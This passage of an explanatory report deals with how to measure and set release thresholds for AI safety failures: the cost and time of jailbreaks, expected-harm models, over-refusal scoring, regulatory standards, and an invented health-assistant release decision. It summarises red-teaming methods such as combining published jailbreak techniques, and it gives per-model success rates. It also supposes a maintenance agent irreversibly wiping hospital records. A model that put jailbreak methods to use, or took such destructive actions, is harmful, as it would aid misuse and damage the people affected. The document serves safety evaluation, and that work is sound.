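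An attacker would pick the method that takes the fewest operations, so the extra training raised the number needed for a break by only about 16%. Even 24.5 trillion operations take a data-center chip less than a second at full speed, which wouldn't deter anybody. Counting operations is a fair way to compare attacks that use very different amounts of computation per attempt, but it is a poor basis for a threshold because it leaves out the attacker's time, the accounts they need and the risk of getting caught.

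The computation needed to elicit harmful output also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. In the safety-trained model, harassment took the most and cybercrime the least. The researchers suggest that safety training data covers some harms much more heavily than others. A single figure for the whole model would have hidden that cybercrime, one of the more serious harms, took the least computation to elicit.

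Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured the cost in dollars. They work at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tested false authority on DeepSeek's model. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and wrote software to combine them. In July 2026, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer on each company's flagship model. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five threat domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

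| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Average cost of finding one | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

To save money, the team first tried every combination on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. It ran the rest on 24 more requests, and then on the full set.

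The dollar figures depend on what the attacker is paying for. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, which appears to be the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one reliable jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding and checking one would cost $206, after accounting for the many near-duplicates among the jailbreaks. Without the cheap first screen, it would cost $954. The order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so the ranking is more reliable than any single dollar figure.

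For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the announcement reports that the team found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This figure comes from a statistical bound of $14,200, which assumes that a universal jailbreak exists and that the attacker searches in the same way. The bound is the same for every model and domain where the random search found nothing, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so it can't be used to rank them. It also depends on how many combinations the team tried. By the rule of three, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random combinations is compatible with up to 0.3% of all combinations being universal. The software can produce more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain.

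The biology results are less reassuring than the others because the automated judge may have missed universal jailbreaks. The random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models, so the announcement is wrong to describe the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. But when people checked the judge, it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks in their sample. If it missed that many everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67%, below the 75% required. The true miss rate must be lower for some attacks, since the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3.

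The attacker's skill changes the price more than any of these details. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Someone choosing at random would need to try about 16 combinations to find one, while the expert would usually succeed on the first. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they cover only the fees for using the model. They also exclude adaptive attacks, which the team left for later because they cost more to run.

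Failure rates can't substitute for these costs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. As with Models A and B, these averages don't show whether an attacker would need many attempts or one well-chosen prompt.

### Hours for some harms and minutes for others

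Time is the closest measure of the effort a human attacker spends. Xander Davies, who leads jailbreak testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The developer had put dedicated work into the biological safeguards and much less into the rest. Reporting that this model "takes five hours to jailbreak" would have been true for biological misuse but badly misleading about the other harms, so a developer needs a separate measurement for every harm it sets a threshold on.

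Davies also compares two models released six months apart. The team broke the older one in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the expert effort required between two such models. Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to the models becoming more capable.

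The team had still broken every model it tried, so time measures only how long a model takes to break. Davies calls it a rough metric, and it depends on the attacker. A tester with two years of jailbreaking experience may need ten minutes where a newcomer needs weeks, but a newcomer who finds the right forum post may succeed immediately.

That last case is the most serious objection to all three measures of effort. Finding a jailbreak takes money or time only once, because after someone publishes it, everyone else can use it with almost no effort. Making jailbreaks harder to find delays the first break and reduces the number of people who can make it, but it doesn't limit the harm afterward. A threshold on effort therefore makes sense only alongside a plan to notice and fix breaks quickly.

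### Turning effort into expected harm

Seven hours may be plenty for a harm that people attempt on a whim but far too little for one they spend months preparing. To tell which, a developer has to estimate how long attackers are willing to try. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measurements could support a threshold at a given level of risk, and presents one worked answer from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

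In their example, red-team members try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each one takes. If a tester would have lost an account along the way, the developer adds the time needed to get another. Experts then estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the damage from one success (D), how the time that people are willing to invest is distributed (f(t)), and the chance of success after investing time t (p(t)):

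expected harm per year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards lower p(t) by using up the attacker's time. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack, of whom 90 will spend 60 days on it and 10 will spend 180. With an unprotected model, the chance of success is 0.5% after 60 days and 2% after 180, so the expected number of successes is

90 × 0.005 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.65 per year

If getting past the safeguards triples the time everything takes, the ten most persistent people get only as far in 180 days as they would otherwise have got in 60. The other 90 get only as far as they would have got in 20 days, which in this example gives them no chance of success. The expected number of successes falls to 10 × 0.005, or 0.05 per year. If 0.03 of those would have happened without any AI model, the model adds 0.02 successes a year, or one every 50 years. The developer multiplies this by the damage from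 one success and compares the result with the harm it tolerates.

This is the same calculation as N × p × h, except that the attacker's effort now determines the failure rate. A developer that can estimate how many people would try, and for how long, can express both frequency and effort as expected harm, which removes much of the apparent conflict between them.

It is doubtful that anyone can estimate those things. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and a tenfold error in the number of attempts produces a tenfold error in the risk. They assume that nobody can cause large-scale harm with less than two weeks of work, and they define the attacker as a novice with less than $30,000. Even FAR.AI's bound of $14,200 is within that budget, so it alone wouldn't show that either of the two strongest models is out of a novice's reach.

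The method is more convincing about what happens after a jailbreak is found. Clymer and colleagues simulated a case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available to everyone. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still had months of other work to do. A developer that committed to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month would have acted in time. They leave open how to handle harms that take only days to carry out.

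### One score that counts over-refusal

A model can do well on every measure described so far by refusing everything, so some testers combine results on harmful and harmless requests in one score. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The index is built from four public test sets and a fifth evaluation that checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

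The company limited the first version of the index to harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse, self-harm, offensive hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias, manipulation and political preference because the right answers there are matters of judgment. It tested commercial models through their makers' own services, but ran open-weight models without safety classifiers, since an attacker could remove them. This is a sensible way to compare what a motivated person could get from each model, though it means the index compares whole commercial products with bare open-weight models.

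The index is most useful to a company choosing among dozens of models, which can't read a system card for each. A developer deciding on a release has a different problem, because a single score lets good results in one place cancel out bad results in another. Suppose an index gave refusals 70% of the weight. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would score

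0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 80 = 93.3

A model that refuses 92% of harmful requests and answers 97% of harmless ones would score 93.5. It would rank slightly higher while helping with eight times as many harmful requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra requests involve, and the score doesn't distinguish petty hacking from nerve agents.

A developer can solve this by requiring a harmful-request failure rate below one value and an over-refusal rate below another, and using a combined score only to choose among the versions that pass both. Changing the weights isn't enough, because any weighted average lets a better result on one rate offset a worse result on the other.

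### What companies and official bodies require

Most published policies on severe AI risks start from what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In the first version of the comparison, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Once a model reaches a threshold, the company has to add safeguards. A capability threshold concerns the most that a model could do for someone who had its full cooperation, so it should be tested with prompts that draw out the model's best performance rather than with a random sample of traffic.

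AISI's guidance applies after a model crosses a capability threshold, when the question is whether its safeguards hold. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what the safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and judge whether this is sufficient. The evidence can include red-teaming, tests on fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, and AISI wants third parties to produce or review some of it. Naming the attacker in advance implies a distribution of adaptive attacks made with that attacker's resources. AISI sets no maximum failure rate or minimum number of hours, and it says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements.

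The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers set their own thresholds. Developers of the most capable models define tiers of systemic risk in advance, decide what level is acceptable, and add a safety margin for uncertainty. Under one such developer's framework, archived by METR (2025), the company compares its risk assessment with its tiers, checks how well its safeguards work, applies a margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The code also expects safeguards to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, so an average over ordinary prompts wouldn't be enough evidence.

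| Standard | What has to stay within limits | Distribution it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies compared by METR | Dangerous capabilities | Prompts that draw out the model's best performance |
| Guidance from AISI | Misuse by named threat actors | Adaptive attacks with those actors' resources |
| EU code of practice | Large-scale risk, with a safety margin | Mainly adversarial prompts, plus any use that could cause such harm |
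| FAR.AI's minimal standard, set out by Timm and colleagues | Reliable jailbreaks from known techniques | Fixed combinations of published attacks |

FAR.AI's standard is the easiest of these to check, because a tester can run the combinations and count the universal jailbreaks. It is also the weakest, because passing it is not evidence that a model can withstand adaptive attacks. Failing it means the model has a flaw that other companies have already fixed. FAR.AI argues that a shared minimum matters because attackers can try another model when one refuses them.

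These standards cover severe risks, and developers set their own limits for everything else, including how often a model may invent a source or give poor medical advice. What counts as acceptable is also unsettled in law. In November 2026, the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put the need to define harms and acceptable risks first in its list of gaps in UK regulation (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

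### Do severity and reversibility decide?

A natural compromise is to judge common, recoverable harms by how often they occur in real traffic, and rare, catastrophic harms by how much effort an attacker needs to cause them. This works in the easiest cases, such as invented sources for the first kind and help with a nerve agent for the second.

Other catastrophic failures involve no attacker, so the time a red team needs to cause them is the wrong measure. Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers irreversibly wipes the patient records and all the backups once in 10 million runs. The developer has to either estimate this very low frequency, using the methods for rare failures, or make the accident impossible by denying the agent permission to delete backups.

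The compromise also fails for a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user. The harm is irreversible, but the user is not trying to break the model. The threshold should apply to the failure rate among suicidal users, who are the worst-affected group.

Spam poses the opposite problem for the compromise. Each message does little harm and people can delete it, so under the compromise the developer would look at the rate in past traffic. But spammers adapt, and one who finds a working prompt can use it to send a million messages. The developer needs to know how much effort it takes to find such a prompt, because the small harms add up when that effort is low.

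In all of these cases, the distribution depends on whether an ordinary user or someone searching for the failure chooses the prompt. Severity then determines how strict the limit is, through h in the formula for the tolerated rate or D in the formula for misuse. The compromise often works because most of the worst harms that language models could contribute to today require someone who intends them. It would work less well for agents that can do great damage by mistake.

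Reversibility determines how much a developer can rely on correcting mistakes after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a classifier within days or withdraw the model, so it can reasonably accept more uncertainty about a harm that develops slowly, as in the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, than about one that is complete before anyone notices. For the fast harm, it should apply the limit to a pessimistic estimate.

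A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. The House of Commons committee lists the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release among the gaps it wants filled. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models whose weights an attacker can change, since the attacker can remove the safeguards. For such a release, the threshold has to apply to what the model can do without safeguards, not to the hours or dollars spent on getting past them.

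## A worked release decision

A team has built an assistant that answers health questions. The team expects one million conversations a day and worries that the assistant might give ordinary users wrong dosage advice or help someone do serious deliberate harm, such as poisoning a person. The case and its numbers, including the test results and limits, are invented, but the figures from named studies are real.

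### Measuring dosage errors

The team first defines a dosage error as advice to take a dose that breaks the limits on the product's label. It counts overcautious answers separately, because overall accuracy mixes the two kinds of mistake. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 consumer questions about two common painkillers. Two models had nearly the same accuracy (53.0% and 54.3%), but one approved 14.0% of the prohibited doses and the other 48.2%. Neither figure predicts an error rate in deployment, because the researchers selected the questions and the right answer to half of them was no.

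Error rates also depend on what users leave out. In *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from caregivers of children with diabetes and counted replies that recommended insulin without clearly warning that earlier insulin might still be working. The rate ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface, but such replies were very rare when the question mentioned a recent dose or meal. The release team therefore replays real conversations from a pilot and tests the finished product as well as the underlying model.

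For simplicity, suppose that every conversation includes one question about a dose. When choosing replies to test, the team oversamples the small groups relative to their share of traffic. A pharmacist who reads the relevant language confirms every error.

| Group | Share of traffic | Replies tested | Errors found | Failure rate | Expected errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English | 90% | 100,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 180 |
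| Heavy typos | 7% | 20,000 | 10 | 0.05% | 35 |
| Less-supported language | 3% | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 300 |

Weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives

0.9 × 0.02% + 0.07 × 0.05% + 0.03 × 1% = 0.0515%

or 515 errors a day. Dividing the 130 errors by the 130,000 replies would give 0.1%, nearly twice as much, because the less-supported language makes up 8% of the test but only 3% of traffic.

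### The average against the worst group

The team's limit is 0.1%. Under a rule based on the average, the assistant passes easily, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04% to 0.06%, so the team releases it to everyone.

But 300 of the 515 daily errors occur in the 3% of conversations in the less-supported language. Those users are 50 times as likely to get a wrong dose as people who write clean English. Their failure rate could rise to 2.6% before the average reached the limit.

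The assistant fails under a worst-group rule because its rate in that language is ten times the limit. This rule is better for dosage errors because the team wants to limit each person's risk. The typo group passes, but only narrowly if the team allows for chance, because the 95% upper bound on its rate is 0.09%.

A gap this large is realistic, at least for small models. Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, asked six models matched medical questions in English and Hausa, and scored the answers from 2 (correct) to −1 (harmful). The five models small enough to run locally averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa. A much larger commercial model dropped only from 2.00 to 1.75, but its scores seem to rest on only eight answers, because service errors removed the rest.

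The team could try a larger model for this language, or train its own model further. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that models trained on medical data in many languages did nearly 40% better on average than the models they were compared with, and that the largest gain in a low-resource language was more than threefold. Adding label information to the prompt might also help, though Kousar and colleagues found that it raised accuracy while sometimes making models overlook missing information. Any fix has to remove nine in ten errors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health replies flagged for a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The same reduction here would leave a failure rate of 0.29%, almost three times the limit.

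Until a fix works, the team can restrict the assistant. According to *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI did something similar with a feature that uses people's medical records, giving it first to a limited group and then beginning to offer it to adults in the United States. The invented team could switch off dosage advice in the less-supported language and instead show label text that a pharmacist has translated. This would prevent 300 errors a day but also withhold 29,700 correct answers, so the label text has to be good enough to replace most of them.

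Some users would probably switch to English, which would create a new group to test. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) varied how simulated patients wrote while keeping the medical facts the same, and models diagnosed patients with poor language skills less accurately. If 10,000 people a day switched and got a wrong dose 0.3% of the time, the restriction would still prevent most of the errors, but the new group would be over the limit.

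### Testing for deliberate harm

The traffic average is useless for the second failure. Suppose one attacker makes 1,000 attempts in a day to get the same dangerous instructions. Even if every attempt succeeded, the failures would make up only 0.1% of the million conversations, which is within the limit, so an assistant that never refused anything could pass.

The other 999,000 conversations don't reduce the risk either. Feng and colleagues extend their scaling law to streams that mix harmless prompts with attempts at one harmful request. For a large stream, the attacker's chance of success depends on the number of harmful attempts. Adding harmless prompts lowers the average failure rate but doesn't change that chance.

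The team therefore tests harmful requests separately and allows at most 5% of them to succeed within 1,000 attempts. It makes 100 randomly altered attempts at each of 200 requests, and 104 of the requests succeed at least once. Fitting the scaling law to the number of successes per request gives α = 0.3 and β = 10. The exact formula then gives:

| Attempts per request | Requests that succeed at least once |
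|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 75% |

With this amount of data, α has a standard error of about 0.04. If we treat the result at 100 attempts as exact, Feng and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71 to 80% for 1,000 attempts. The uncertainty doesn't matter here, because the 52% measured at 100 attempts is more than ten times the limit.

Someone typing one attempt a minute would need almost 17 hours to make a thousand random attempts, but a script could make them in minutes. To learn what a skilled attacker can do, the team hires three experts to attack the whole product and revise their prompts as they go. The team requires that finding a universal jailbreak take the experts at least 40 hours, because it believes that few people who would misuse this product would work longer than that. It doesn't require the experts to fail, since AISI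 has broken every system it tested. One expert finds a universal jailbreak after six hours.

The adaptive test can also change the decision after a fix. Suppose a new classifier cuts the success rate at 1,000 random attempts to 3%, which passes. If an expert who knows how the classifier works still gets past it in 15 hours, the assistant isn't ready for release.

### The decision

| Behavior | Governing distribution | Statistic and limit | Result | Action |
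|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, clean English | Real conversations in this group | Failure rate, at most 0.1% | 0.02% | Release once the harm tests pass |
| Wrong dose, heavy typos | Real conversations in this group | Failure rate, at most 0.1% | 0.05% | Release on the same condition, and retest with more replies |
| Wrong dose, less-supported language | Real conversations in this group | Failure rate, at most 0.1% | 1% | Restrict to checked label text until a fix passes |
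| Deliberate harm, persistent attacker | Random alterations of harmful requests | Share that succeed within 1,000 attempts, at most 5% | 75% | Fix, then retest |
| Deliberate harm, skilled attacker | Adaptive attacks on the whole product | Expert time to a universal jailbreak, at least 40 hours | 6 hours | Fix, then retest with experts who know the fix |

The team can't release the assistant to anyone yet, because an attacker could use the English version. Once the assistant passes both harm tests, the team can release it with the language restriction in place.

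The clean English group in the first row may still have a high error rate on one topic. If one in 10,000 of its conversations were a caregiver's question about insulin, and the assistant got half of those questions wrong, they would account for only 45 of the group's 180 daily errors, and the group would still pass. The team should therefore sort the confirmed errors by topic and test any recurring topic as its own group.

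### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the case the same. A dash means the change does not affect that result.

| Assumption changed | Dosage errors, average | Dosage errors, worst group | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05%, passes | 1%, fails | 75%, fails |
| The judge catches only half of the dosage errors | 0.103%, fails (reversed) | 2%, fails | – |
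| Only 5 of the 100 errors in the less-supported language are real | 0.02%, passes | 0.05%, passes (reversed) | – |
| The less-supported language grows to 10% of traffic | 0.12%, fails (reversed) | 1%, fails | – |
| An attacker gets two attempts | – | – | 5.5%, fails |
| An attacker gets one attempt | – | – | 2.9%, passes (reversed) |

The pharmacists read only the replies that an automated judge had flagged, so they never saw the errors it missed. If it misses half, the release fails the average rule. To rule this out, the pharmacists could read about 6,200 of the replies that passed, sampled in proportion to traffic. Finding no errors would put the true average below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The team could also give the judge 100 replies with known errors and count how many it flags. This takes less work but is less convincing, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's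 own.

Anything else that doubles the true rate would have the same effect. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from recent traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average, so the average result is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests.

The worst-group result could reverse only if more than nine in ten of the errors in the less-supported language were false alarms. That is unlikely after a pharmacist has confirmed them, but people can disagree about what counts as an error. In the Hausa study, two raters agreed poorly on which answers were harmful (a kappa of 0.22), mainly because one of them counted garbled replies to emergencies as harmful. Settling on one rule for those cases lowered the small models' share of harmful answers in Hausa from 38% to 25%. The same proportional reduction would lower the invented team's 1% to about 0.66%, which still fails.

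If the team can't have people read every flagged reply, it can correct the rate with the formula for judge errors. The variance formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* implies that, when failures are this rare, most of the uncertainty the judge adds comes from its false-alarm rate, so most of the human labels should go to acceptable replies. The team should also publish the uncorrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted limits, reports the uncorrected figures as its main result and the corrected ones as a sensitivity check.

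Correcting the judge's errors is also unlikely to bring the assistant within the 5% limit for deliberate harm. The judge counted 104 requests as successful, and people would have to confirm no more than 10 of them for the measured rate to meet the limit. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated only 1,437 of 6,642 flagged replies as harmful. If the same share held here and each request had one flagged reply, people would still confirm about 22 requests. Many requests would have several flagged replies, and people who read them all would probably confirm more.

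The decision under the average rule reverses once the less-supported language passes about 8% of traffic, which a launch in one new country could cause. The average can also improve without anyone getting a better answer. If half of that language's users stopped using the assistant, the average would fall to 0.037%. The worst-group result doesn't depend on traffic shares, so neither change affects it.

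A group's own failure rate can change too. If the pilot's users typed more carefully than the public will, 1% may be too low, especially since Zhao and colleagues found that typos often do more damage outside English. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to system prompts may explain part of this. The team should therefore repeat the dosage test regularly, even if it hasn't changed the model.

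If attackers get only one attempt, the assistant passes against a persistent attacker instead of failing. To enforce that limit, the team would have to suspend every account after its first harmful request, which would also shut out some honest users, such as a worried parent whose question about poisons was misclassified as harmful. An attacker with a second account would get a second attempt, and the assistant would fail again. The limit wouldn't change the expert's result, and a published jailbreak may need only one attempt.
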